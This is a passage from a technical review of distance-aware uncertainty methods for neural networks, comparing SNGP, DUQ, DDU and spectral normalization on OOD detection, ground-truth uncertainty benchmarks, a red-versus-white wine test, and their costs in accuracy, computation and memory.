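where p_net is the network's own prediction, p₀ is the uniform prediction and n₀ is a fixed weight. Suppose n₀ is 1, there are ten classes and the network gives one of them a probability of 1. With a count of 9, the final probability for that class is 0.91. With a count near 0, it falls to about 0.1.

In toy problems, combining residual connections with spectral normalization reduced feature collapse, and Charpentier and colleagues credit most of that reduction to the residual connections. But the two-moons network of Liu and colleagues had residual connections and still showed feature collapse without spectral normalization.

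On real images, the full recipe improved OOD detection for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but had no significant effect for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer. In the SNGP ablation, the effect was slightly negative on CIFAR-10 and slightly positive on CIFAR-100. The direction of such small effects seems to depend on the rest of the method.

The recipe also made the networks less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. One test used handwritten digits with one of the three colour channels set to zero. Colour does not affect a digit's label, but a network that preserves distance has to represent the colour anyway, and Charpentier and colleagues suggest that this extra information interferes with classification. The sensitivity that helps flag unfamiliar images can therefore also cause errors on images that are still recognizable.

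The choice of pretraining dataset made a larger difference. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, DUE's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.817 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 0.902 after pretraining on ImageNet. In a separate test with a smaller network, changing the kernel of DUE's Gaussian process moved the AUROC only between 0.757 and 0.762. Reconstruction, which MIR uses to keep information in the features, did not prevent collapse in the toy problems, where some features irrelevant to the label still disappeared completely.

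### A benchmark with known uncertainty

AUROC tests a model's uncertainty only indirectly. Postels and colleagues found that a method can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated when the data shift. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates directly with correct values in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026).

Real data do not come with correct values for uncertainty, so the benchmark keeps the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but replaces the quantities to be predicted. Its procedure is:

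1. Choose a probability distribution over functions, called the prior.
2. Draw one function from it, apply it to the real inputs and add noise of known size.
3. Use the prior and the training examples to work out which functions remain plausible, and how plausible each one is.
4. Measure how wrong the trained model would be, on average, across those functions.

For squared error, the true epistemic uncertainty at an input x is

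U(x) = Var[ F(x) ] + ( m(x) − ŷ(x) )²

where F is a function drawn from those that remain plausible, m(x) is their average value at x and ŷ(x) is the model's prediction. If the plausible functions have an average of 5 and a variance of 4 at some input, and the model predicts 6, its epistemic uncertainty there is 4 + 1 = 5. The model may happen to be right, because the function that generated the data may also give 6. The training data could not have established that, so the uncertainty remains 5.

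Wizgall and colleagues built 312 tasks using three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small neural networks), four noise models and two patterns of training coverage, and repeated each task with ten random seeds. They tested 17 methods and measured the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty estimates and the true uncertainties. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks all inputs correctly from least to most uncertain.

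The correlations for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Two Gaussian processes that work directly on the inputs and SNGP-Het, a regression version of SNGP, were the top three methods under every prior. SNGP-Het's correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning without spectral normalization.

That gap cannot be credited to spectral normalization alone, because the deep kernel model had no residual connections, compressed its features to between two and eight numbers, assumed the same noise at every input and used a different Gaussian process layer. The priors also tend to produce functions that take similar values at nearby inputs, which suits distance-based methods. Still, SNGP-Het ranked in the top three whether or not the data came from a Gaussian process.

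### Spectral normalization against weight decay

To isolate the effect of the constraint, Wizgall and colleagues trained three versions of each of eight neural network methods that don't normally use it. The first version was unmodified, the second had spectral normalization on every layer of the feature extractor, and the third, the control, had strong weight decay, a standard regularizer that pulls the weights towards zero during training. If limiting the weights were all that mattered, strong weight decay should do about as well as spectral normalization.

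They measured distance preservation in four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 random pairs of test inputs, and use the same pairs for all three versions.
2. Compute the distance between the two inputs in each pair, and between their features.
3. Keep the quarter of the pairs whose inputs are closest together.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the input distances and the feature distances.

Suppose three pairs of inputs have distances of 1, 2 and 3. Feature distances of 10, 20 and 21 preserve the order and give a rank correlation of 1, while feature distances of 10, 2 and 5 give −0.5. The measure ignores uniform stretching, which is harmless. It describes typical pairs, whereas the bi-Lipschitz constants describe the worst ones. However, it only compares test inputs with each other, so it could miss an OOD input that the network maps onto the features of training inputs.

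Across the eight methods, spectral normalization raised preservation by an average of 0.21, and strong weight decay raised it by 0.01. The effect on the uncertainty estimates depended on the method:

| Method | Change in correlation with true uncertainty: spectral normalization | Same change: weight decay | Change in preservation: spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 | +0.172 |
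| Laplace with a GP prior | +0.108 | +0.046 | +0.155 |
| Error predictor | +0.108 | +0.020 | +0.345 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.023 | +0.184 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | −0.016 | +0.237 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | +0.244 |
| Ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.179 |
| Ensemble on subsamples | −0.026 | −0.035 | +0.150 |

The first four methods estimate uncertainty from the features of a single network. Both Laplace methods put a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer, much as SNGP does. The error predictor trains another network to predict the errors of the main one, and the evidential network outputs uncertainty directly. All four gained between 0.10 and 0.11 from spectral normalization, and at most about half as much from weight decay.

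The other four methods measure how much predictions vary between networks. One of them, SWAG, samples its networks from around the path of a single training run. Spectral normalization also made these networks preserve distances better, but it did not improve their uncertainty estimates, and it made SWAG's clearly worse. Placing an input correctly in each network's feature space does not necessarily make the networks' predictions vary more.

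### Whether preservation explains the gain

The gain of 0.10 to 0.11 in correlation does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimates improved, because the correlation can also rise when prediction error falls. Spectral normalization cut the prediction error of the four single-network methods to between 38 and 48 per cent of its former level, and the true uncertainty U(x) includes that error. When a model predicts badly, much of U(x) consists of errors that may not be detectable from its features. As its predictions improve, U(x) moves closer to the variance of the plausible functions, which every method in the benchmark tracked more closely.

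Comparing the estimates with that variance alone avoids the problem, because the variance depends on the training data and the prior but not on the model. On this measure, spectral normalization still raised the correlation by 0.077 for Laplace, 0.092 for Laplace with a GP prior, 0.258 for the error predictor and 0.154 for the evidential network. Weight decay raised it by 0.023 to 0.041, so the uncertainty estimates themselves improved with both methods.

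Wizgall and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether preservation was responsible. They fitted a regression that predicts the change in a method's correlation with the variance from the changes in preservation, prediction error and depth, and from whether the network had spectral normalization or weight decay. If spectral normalization works by preserving distance, knowing that a network had it should not improve the prediction once the regression accounts for the other changes.

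For the same change in error and depth, a rise in preservation one standard deviation larger went with a gain in correlation that was 0.40 standard deviations larger for Laplace and 0.51 larger for Laplace with a GP prior. The remaining effect of spectral normalization was indistinguishable from zero (0.00 and −0.08). Lower prediction error also contributed to the gain, but less than preservation did.

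The comparison also held among the spectrally normalized networks alone, where the figures were 0.44 and 0.64. The error predictor and the evidential network showed no such relation, so their gains must have another cause. The error predictor had the largest rise in distance preservation and the largest gain in correlation with the variance, so comparing only averages would have suggested a strong link between the two.

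Even for the Laplace methods, the evidence doesn't prove that preserving distance improves the uncertainty scores. Wizgall and colleagues tuned each version separately, and the spectrally normalized networks often ended up deeper. For Laplace with a GP prior, the average rose from 1.4 to 2.6 residual blocks. The regression adjusts for depth but cannot adjust for every other difference between the tuned networks. Nobody varied distance preservation by itself. One way to do so would be to append the raw input to the features, which increases preservation without limiting any weights.

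The experiment was also limited to regression with one of the four noise models and balanced training coverage, which left out the benchmark's OOD scenario. The networks had at most four residual blocks, with no batch normalization and no loss of dimensions between blocks. They come much closer to meeting the conditions of the bi-Lipschitz theorem than a Wide ResNet does, although their spectral bound could be as high as 3.

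### When the constraint matters and when the output layer does

The Laplace methods are the clearest example of why the constraint can matter. Their epistemic uncertainty depends on an input only through its features, so under feature collapse, different inputs with the same features get the same uncertainty. With spectral normalization, these methods came close to SNGP-Het even without a distance-based kernel. A simple output layer can therefore work well in small networks if the features preserve enough information.

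In the image classifiers, changing the output layer had a larger effect than spectral normalization. Replacing softmax with a Gaussian process helped on all four dataset pairs, while spectral normalization sometimes helped slightly and sometimes hurt slightly. Charpentier and colleagues found that the choice of density model can matter even more. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, NatPN's density score detected OOD images with an AUROC of 0.510, barely better than chance, when it used a simple model of the feature density, and 0.729 when it used a more flexible one. The simple model did poorly even though the features trained with the flexible model held useful information about OOD images.

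The two sets of results conflict most on depth. In the tabular experiments, deeper networks without spectral normalization preserved distances less well (a correlation of −0.57 between depth and preservation), and spectral normalization helped the Laplace methods more as depth increased. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that spectral normalization may be even more important in larger networks. But in the SNGP ablation, it hardly helped a 28-layer Wide ResNet.

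Batch normalization and the loose bound may have prevented spectral normalization from preserving distances in the Wide ResNet. Alternatively, spectral normalization may have preserved pixel distances that are of little use for telling photographs apart. Measuring preservation in the image networks, as Wizgall and colleagues did in the tabular ones, would help distinguish these explanations. If spectral normalization left preservation unchanged, a stricter constraint would be worth trying. If preservation rose and the AUROC did not, the choice of distance would be the problem.

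## Is distance from the training data the right thing to measure?

A network could preserve distances perfectly and still produce poor uncertainty scores, because the scores can be no better than the distance they are based on. For photographs, that distance is a difference between pixel values.

### Pixel distance and meaning

A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph of a bird has 3,072 values, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Painting a frog over the bird might change only an 8 by 8 patch, which has 192 values. If each of them changes by 0.3, the picture moves about 4.2, so the brighter bird is farther from the original than the frog is.

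Liu and colleagues reply that the relevant metric is a "suitable" one, and that a network may reshape distances as it computes its features. The bi-Lipschitz condition allows this. If the network stretches the change from bird to frog 1.4 times as much as the change in brightness, the frog becomes more distant than the same bird at a different brightness. An L₂/L₁ of 1.4 is enough to allow that, and the bounds for real networks are far looser.

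But the same bounds also allow the network to stretch a change in brightness more than a change of object, and spectral normalization does not favour either. It limits the singular values of a weight matrix W, which do not depend on what the input directions mean. Suppose we scramble every image with a rotation Q of pixel space, which preserves all distances but makes the pictures unrecognizable. A fully connected first layer can compensate by using WQᵀ instead of W. The two matrices have the same singular values, so spectral normalization constrains the network equally on the scrambled and original images. Postels and colleagues make the same point when they note that spectral normalization corresponds to straight-line distance.

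Any sensitivity to meaning must therefore come from the labels, the architecture, the data augmentation or earlier training. Labels encourage the network to stretch differences between the familiar classes, but not differences that only unfamiliar objects would show. Augmentation with brighter and darker copies trains the network to ignore brightness, which conflicts with the lower bound because the bound limits how much any difference can shrink. This may partly explain why augmentation raised SNGP's AUROC on house numbers by more than spectral normalization did.

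### Red wine and white wine

Tables of physical measurements avoid most of the pixel problem, because each coordinate is a meaningful quantity. In the August 2026 study, Wizgall and colleagues tested whether distance is enough in that setting, using 11 chemical measurements of wine. They trained the methods in their benchmark on white wines with artificial targets, then used each method's epistemic uncertainty to separate 1,500 red wines from 1,500 held-out white ones.

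Red wine as a whole is chemically far from white wine, so this was easy. They then removed the help that distance gives:

1. Fit a Mahalanobis distance to the white training wines and compute it for every test wine.
2. Sort the test wines, red and white together, into 20 groups by distance.
3. In each group, keep equal numbers of red and white wines, chosen at random.

About 134 wines of each colour remained. The whites were unusually far from the centre of the training data and the reds unusually close to it. The AUROC results, averaged over 15 runs, were:

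| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to the ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Laplace with spectral normalization | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP-Het did slightly worse than plain distance on the full set, and after matching it was barely better than chance (95 per cent interval 0.507 to 0.585). The classifier scored 0.954, so the measurements still distinguished the two colours. The matched reds had much less sulphur dioxide than white wine, and higher acidity and pH.

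Suppose the training wines form a round cloud in two dimensions, the matched whites lie all around a circle of radius 3 about its centre, and the matched reds sit together at one place on that circle. All the matched wines are then the same distance from the centre. A classifier trained on both colours can learn the direction in which the reds lie, but a model trained only on white wine has no data that distinguishes that direction from the others.

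The matching was designed to defeat distance-based methods, so a low score for one is expected, but even perfect epistemic uncertainty would not have done much better. For the tasks drawn from a Gaussian process prior, Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the true variance of the plausible functions. It was 1.36 times as high on the matched reds as on the matched whites, yet it separated them with an AUROC of only 0.643. The ensemble scored 0.645 on the same tasks. Bad uncertainty estimates therefore don't explain most of the gap between the ensemble and the classifier, since the reds were recognizably different but the right prediction for them was only a little more uncertain.

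SNGP-Het missed that small rise, and its median uncertainty was 15 per cent lower on the matched reds than on the matched whites. Within the white wines, however, its uncertainty followed the true variance much better than the ensemble's did, even though the ensemble was better at detecting red wine. After allowing for distance, the rank correlation with the true variance was 0.76 for SNGP-Het and 0.37 for the ensemble.

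The same thing happened across all the methods. Their rankings on the full wine test closely matched their rankings at estimating true epistemic uncertainty, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 (converted from the study's agreement statistic). After matching, the correlation fell to about 0.28. Wizgall and colleagues treat this result as an illustration because it rests on one pair of datasets and a small matched sample.

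### Telling right from wrong as conditions change

In practice, inputs often become unfamiliar gradually, as fog thickens or the light fades. A detector that flags every foggy image would get an excellent AUROC for OOD detection. But if the classifier still labels most of those images correctly, the detector would do little to help the user find the wrong predictions.

Postels and colleagues tested this in the 2022 version of their study. They trained classifiers on clean CIFAR images and tested them on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained segmentation networks on street photographs, which they corrupted for testing, and on midday scenes from a driving simulator. The simulator's test scenes ran through to dusk, with increasing rain. In each case they computed an AUROC for how well the uncertainty scores separated wrong predictions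 from correct ones, rather than OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. They call this calibration, but it uses only the order of the scores, because most of these methods do not output probabilities.

| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
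| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

Postels and colleagues report that the single-network methods were competitive at OOD detection. SNGP detected errors better than softmax in three of the four tests and equally well in the driving simulator. MIR was slightly better than softmax at this on corrupted CIFAR-10 but worse in the other tests, and DUQ and DDU were worse in every test for which they have results. In the driving simulator, DDU's density detected errors worse than chance, because it tended to be slightly higher for pixels the network got wrong than for those it got right. DDU's segmentation was nearly as accurate as that of the other networks.

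Their explanation is that SNGP's score comes from its predictions, whereas DDU's comes only from where the features lie. Features carry information that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. Fading light is a plausible example because it changes nearly every pixel without moving the cars or pedestrians, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

This test was partly unfair to DDU, because it used DDU's density without the softmax entropy that is meant to go with it. But DDU ignores entropy when the density is low, so it can't rank predictions on badly corrupted images. The implementation may also have been weak, since the same group's version of DDU detected house numbers far less well than the original did.

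If preserving distance made these scores good, a stronger constraint should usually improve them until it harms accuracy. Postels and colleagues checked this by training networks on handwritten digits with constraints of various strengths and testing them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For MIR, which preserves information by reconstruction, the rank correlation between constraint strength and ranking quality was 0.96. For DUQ it was −0.83, so stronger gradient penalties went with worse rankings. The correlations for SNGP (0.61) and DDU (−0.43) are harder to interpret because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint in those methods, but neither was strong.

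They suspect that the constraint fails to help because straight-line distance is not meaningful for images. Rotated digits are an awkward test of that idea because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, yet a classifier that confidently labels it a 9 is counted as wrong. The network was also small, with three hidden layers, and unless it had residual connections, spectral normalization would not have given it a lower bound on distances.

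### Membership and uncertainty are different quantities

The wine experiment showed a difference between how recognizable an input is and how uncertain its label is. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) derive the ideal score for each, and the two scores have little in common.

For OOD detection, the ideal score is the likelihood ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

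where p_id is the density of familiar inputs and p_ood the density of the unfamiliar ones. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The labels and the classifier's errors do not appear in it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the likelihood ratio can differ from distance. Let familiar inputs be single numbers from a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD inputs come from one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density at x is then e^(2x − 2), which increases with x. An input of −4 is very rare in the training data, but it is about 22,000 times likelier under the familiar distribution than under the OOD one, so the ideal detector accepts it, while a distance score rejects it.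 Over all inputs, the AUROC is 0.921 for the ideal score and 0.855 for distance from 0.

Nobody can compute the ratio without knowing p_ood. If the OOD inputs come from a Gaussian centred at −2 instead, the score e^(2x − 2) gets an AUROC of 0.079, while distance still gets 0.855. If they come from both sides equally often, the ratio rises with the distance from 0, so distance is the ideal score. Distance is therefore a sensible target when unfamiliar inputs could lie in any direction, but it works very badly when they lie among the familiar ones. With OOD inputs tightly clustered around 0 (a standard deviation of 0.1), its AUROC is only 0.06.

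The ideal score for epistemic uncertainty is different. Paplhám and colleagues define it in terms of regret, which is the classifier's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, and each mistake has a loss of 1. A classifier that answers "dog" has an expected loss of 0.7, while the best predictor answers "cat" and has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier's regret is 0.4. If the classifier also answers "cat", its regret is zero, even though it has a 0.3 probability of being wrong.

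Suppose a classifier trained only on photographs correctly labels a pencil drawing of a cat. The likelihood ratio is high because the training data contained no drawings, but the regret is zero. If the classifier mislabels a rare kind of photograph from the training source, the likelihood ratio is low but the regret is high. A score can be ideal for both tasks only if regret and the likelihood ratio rank the inputs in the same order.

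Distance-aware scores can fall between the two. For the decision to withhold a prediction, Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic parts:

(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x), with λ between 1/2 and 1

At λ = 1/2 the score minimizes all errors on the accepted inputs, and at λ = 1 it minimizes only the avoidable ones. Someone deciding which scans to pass to a doctor would usually want to minimize all errors, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not be enough, because it leaves out the unavoidable ones.

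One study compared fourteen methods on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of their answers in place of the true probabilities. The ranking by regret was largely unlike the rankings by OOD detection and active learning, and some pairs of methods traded places between the top and the bottom. Each ranking hardly changed between random seeds, so chance does not explain the disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, one of the datasets, people had labelled only ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because the regret test covers familiar images, while the OOD test depends on unfamiliar ones.

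A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and co-authors had already suggested this. They tested nineteen methods on OOD detection, withholding predictions, calibration and estimating label noise, and found that different methods were best at different tasks. A method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were often nearly the same, with rank correlations of at least 0.78, which they took as a failure to separate the two. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be correlated, since classifiers often err on ambiguous images. In Wizgall and colleagues' tabular tasks, where the true quantities are known, the correlation between the noise and the variance of the plausible functions averaged 0.42. SNGP-Het's two estimates had a correlation of 0.46, so it separated them about as much as it should.

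### How much better features could help

Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for OOD detection. In their argument about features, they divide the errors into two kinds, and distance-aware training affects each kind differently.

The first kind of error occurs when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The task did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate the size of this error in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, the classifier's AUROC was below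 0.95 on a difficult set of new objects.

Their claim that the remaining error is irreducible is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. They also used ordinary or pretrained networks. Feature collapse is the error that a bi-Lipschitz constraint is meant to reduce, so the result supports changing the training as much as it supports abandoning the approach.

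Other errors occur when the features do contain the difference but irrelevant differences obscure it in the score. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the Mahalanobis score's performance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance. A distance constraint cannot fix this problem and may make it worse, since it makes the network keep more directions whether or not they matter.

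They argue against epistemic uncertainty because it disappears with enough data. With unlimited familiar examples, no uncertainty remains about a model's weights, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. They put a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a fixed network and found that OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. SNGP has the same kind of last layer, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it has the same weakness. The argument applies less to DUE, whose inducing points largely avoid the problem.

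Near-zero uncertainty far from the training data is sometimes correct. If a quantity is known to depend linearly on its input, precise measurements at 0 and 1 determine its value at 100, even though 100 is far from the training data.

Some bad results have a simpler cause, an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the classifier's training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because a faulty benchmark can be repaired but a mismatch between the score and the task cannot.

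### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

DDU measures the density of the features instead of a distance, which adds a problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised for density-based detection in general. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a change of coordinates that changes volumes also changes the density.

Suppose the light reaching a sensor has an intensity x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no intensity looks more familiar than another. If the sensor records z = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. The brighter input now looks unusual, even though the inputs and their frequencies haven't changed. Rescaling like this happens in practice, since ordinary image files store roughly the square root of the light intensity.

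The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, as Li and colleagues point out. Recording z = x² instead of x divides both p_ood and p_id by 2x, so the factor cancels in the ratio but remains in the density alone. Distance also changes with the recording. Squaring the readings shrinks the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 from 0.1 to 0.03 and widens the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.1 to 0.17.

A bi-Lipschitz feature extractor scales distances by a factor between two constants, L₁ and L₂. If it keeps the number of dimensions d, it scales small volumes by a factor between L₁ᵈ and L₂ᵈ. The ratio of the densities at two points can therefore differ from its value in the input coordinates by a factor of at most (L₂/L₁)ᵈ. This limit is useful in one dimension, but with 640 dimensions and L₂/L₁ of only 1.1, it is about 3 × 10²⁶. The same network preserves the order of any two distances that differ by a factor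 of more than 1.1, but its constraint guarantees almost nothing about the order of the densities.

This is again a worst case, because a network that stretches all regions equally multiplies every density by the same factor and preserves their order. Only uneven stretching does harm. No constraint can correct a poor choice of input coordinates, however. A network that preserved distances perfectly would also preserve whatever is arbitrary about the pixel scale.

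High density is also a poor sign of familiarity when there are many dimensions. If a class had 640 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, almost all its members would lie about 25 from the class mean. DDU would still give its highest density to an input whose features fell exactly on the mean. Nearest-neighbour distance would also miss this input, because it would be only about 25 from each member, while two members are typically 36 apart. The bi-Lipschitz condition does not prevent any of this. The effect is smaller for real features because they vary strongly in far fewer directions.

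Fitting the density more accurately does not necessarily improve OOD detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. OOD detection improved at every step, even though the model fit the familiar features less and less well. Measuring each direction in units of its spread can recover a difference that the network has shrunk, as it did for the input (1, 1000), but it also magnifies directions in which familiar images hardly vary and which may be only noise. In the DDU experiments, however, closer-fitting covariance matrices helped with unfamiliar photographs, though not with house numbers.

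## What distance-aware training costs in accuracy, computation and scale

On ImageNet, SNGP was almost as accurate as an ordinary network. In 2022 Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with spectral normalization, the GP layer, both or neither, and tested them on clean images and on artificially corrupted copies:

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean |
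|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 40.5% | 3.2% |
| Spectral normalization only | 76.4% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GP layer only | 76.0% | 41.3% | 1.7% |
| Both (SNGP) | 76.1% | 41.1% | 1.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 44.9% | 1.7% |
| Ensemble of ten SNGP networks | 78.1% | 44.9% | 3.9% |

In this test, spectral normalization raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points with an ordinary output layer and by 0.1 with a GP layer, so SNGP's small loss of accuracy came from the GP layer. That loss amounts to about 50 extra errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The ensemble classified about 900 more of these images correctly than SNGP did, a lead of 1.8 percentage points that grew to 3.8 on corrupted images.

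SNGP had the lowest calibration error on clean images, but spectral normalization alone more than doubled the ordinary network's calibration error. On corrupted images, spectral normalization alone reduced that error from 10.3 to 7.4 per cent. This pattern would appear if the network had become less confident on every image, because ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images. The ensemble of SNGP networks had three times the calibration error of a single SNGP network, probably because averaging lowers confidence and the members were already well calibrated.

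Accuracy also changed little on other datasets. SNGP's accuracy was 0.1 points below the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.1 points above it on CLINC. The gap on CIFAR-10 grew to 0.4 points when both networks were trained with AugMix. DDU's spectral normalization did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, a network with a GP layer and the gradient penalty reached 79.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 with spectral normalization or no constraint, and 80.4 for an ordinary network. The penalty also raised the calibration error from 3.4 to 11.2 per cent, which eliminated the GP layer's improvement. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, DUQ itself reached 78.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.8 for an ordinary network.

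Liu and colleagues left DUQ out of their ImageNet table because they found it difficult to scale. They say it tended to over-constrain the network and make it less accurate than an ordinary one. They developed a competing method, but Mukhoti and colleagues also had trouble with DUQ, on only a hundred classes. DUQ's output layer also becomes very large, because each class has its own weight matrix. With 2,048 features, a thousand classes and centroids of 512 numbers, these matrices would contain about a billion weights, some forty times as many as a ResNet-50.

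### Why a tight bound limits what a network can learn

A residual block computes x + g(x), and giving g a Lipschitz constant of α limits how much g(x) can differ between two inputs. If α is close to zero, the block adds nearly the same vector to every input, which does little to separate the classes.

Ten blocks with α = 0.01 can increase a distance by at most a factor of 1.10. If a handwritten 3 and an 8 differ by 0.1 in the input, their features differ by at most 0.11. SNGP's kernel would give them a similarity of at least 0.994, so its GP layer would have difficulty assigning them different labels. A softmax layer could separate them with very large weights if the constraint did not apply to it.

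Even with α just below 1, blocks cannot represent some functions. Suppose one class fills a disc in the plane and the other forms a ring around it. Blocks with α below 1 can stretch and bend the plane but cannot fold or tear it, so the ring still surrounds the disc after any number of blocks, and no straight line can separate the classes. Without the limit, a block could map each point to its distance from the centre, which would make the classes easy to separate. Extra dimensions or an output layer with curved boundaries also help.

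The gradient penalty can also push residual blocks towards the identity for a different reason, which Liu and colleagues gave in 2020. With one input variable, the slope of x + g(x) is 1 + g′(x). The penalty favours a slope of size 1, which requires g′(x) to be 0 or −2. A smooth g cannot jump between those values, so if its slope starts near zero, the penalty pushes g towards a constant. With many variables, the gradient can change direction without changing length, and DUQ penalizes only the gradient of the whole network's summed class scores. The argument therefore explains why blocks might move towards the identity, but does not prove that they must become identities.

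### Choosing the bound without OOD images

Liu and colleagues recommend trying c = 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and choosing the smallest value at which the network still predicts as well as the original. In their experiments, they chose the value that gave the held-out labels the highest probability. Both rules require only familiar data, so they avoid the main tuning problem of the 2018 Mahalanobis detector.

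The second rule, however, selects a tight bound only if that improves predictions on familiar inputs. The first suits the purpose better because it selects the tightest bound that accuracy allows.

The chosen spectral norm bounds were 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 0.95 for CLINC and 10 for the bacterial DNA. Liu and colleagues attribute the large bounds for convolutional layers partly to inaccurate control of the true spectral norm and partly to rescaling by batch normalization and dropout. The usual shortcut for estimating the norm of a 3 by 3 convolution can underestimate it by a factor of three, so a nominal bound of 6 could allow a true norm of 18.

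SNGP's accuracy loss on ImageNet is small partly because Liu and colleagues chose the spectral norm bound for good predictions. At the bound they chose, c = 6, the formal guarantee of distance preservation no longer applies. The experiment does not measure how much accuracy SNGP would lose with a bound below 1. That loss can be severe, as Franchi and colleagues found on driving scenes.

Each value of c also requires a new training run, so trying five values takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks, although only the selected network has to run afterwards.

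### Computation during training

For a dense layer with an m × n weight matrix W, one round of power iteration multiplies one vector by W and another by Wᵀ. This takes 2mn multiplications, and rescaling the weights takes another mn. The 2022 paper describes the cost as proportional to the sum of the layer widths, which is too low for dense layers because both products use every weight.

Spectral normalization adds little computation compared with ordinary training. A forward pass with B examples takes Bmn multiplications in this layer, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Spectral normalization adds 3mn multiplications to this total of about 3Bmn, an increase of about 1/B. Liu and colleagues used 32 examples per processor core, which makes the extra arithmetic about 3 per cent. Training time can increase by more than that, because processors handle single vectors less efficiently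 than large batches.

For a convolution, the accurate form of power iteration applies the convolution and its transpose to one image-shaped array. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes for a single image, or 2 per cent of the work for a training batch of 32. The inaccurate shortcut takes even less, but saving at most 2 per cent seems a poor reason to leave the true norm uncertain.

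Longer training can add more computation than the method's extra arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for 250 passes through the CIFAR data, compared with 200 in the original Wide ResNet recipe, and reported that the longer schedule with a lower learning rate worked better. DUQ's gradient penalty slowed training far more, making it nearly as slow as training five networks.

In the last pass through the data, SNGP's GP layer adds about a million multiplications per example to update the 1,024 × 1,024 precision matrix. Inverting that matrix takes roughly a billion multiplications but happens only once. For comparison, a ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications to process a single image.

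### Memory with a thousand classes

The main cost of some methods is storing what they need to compute uncertainty. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a thousand classes, using four bytes per number, the requirements are:

| Stored numbers | How many | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.1 GB |
| Weights of an ensemble of ten | 250 million | 1 GB |
| SNGP, one shared precision matrix | 1.05 million | 0.004 GB |
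| SNGP, one precision matrix per class | 1.05 billion | 4.2 GB |
| DDU, one covariance matrix per class | 4.2 billion | 16.8 GB |

DDU's matrices take as much memory as about 170 copies of the network. They are symmetric, so storing only half of each reduces this to about 85 copies. DDU's total computation is comparable to running an ensemble of two networks.

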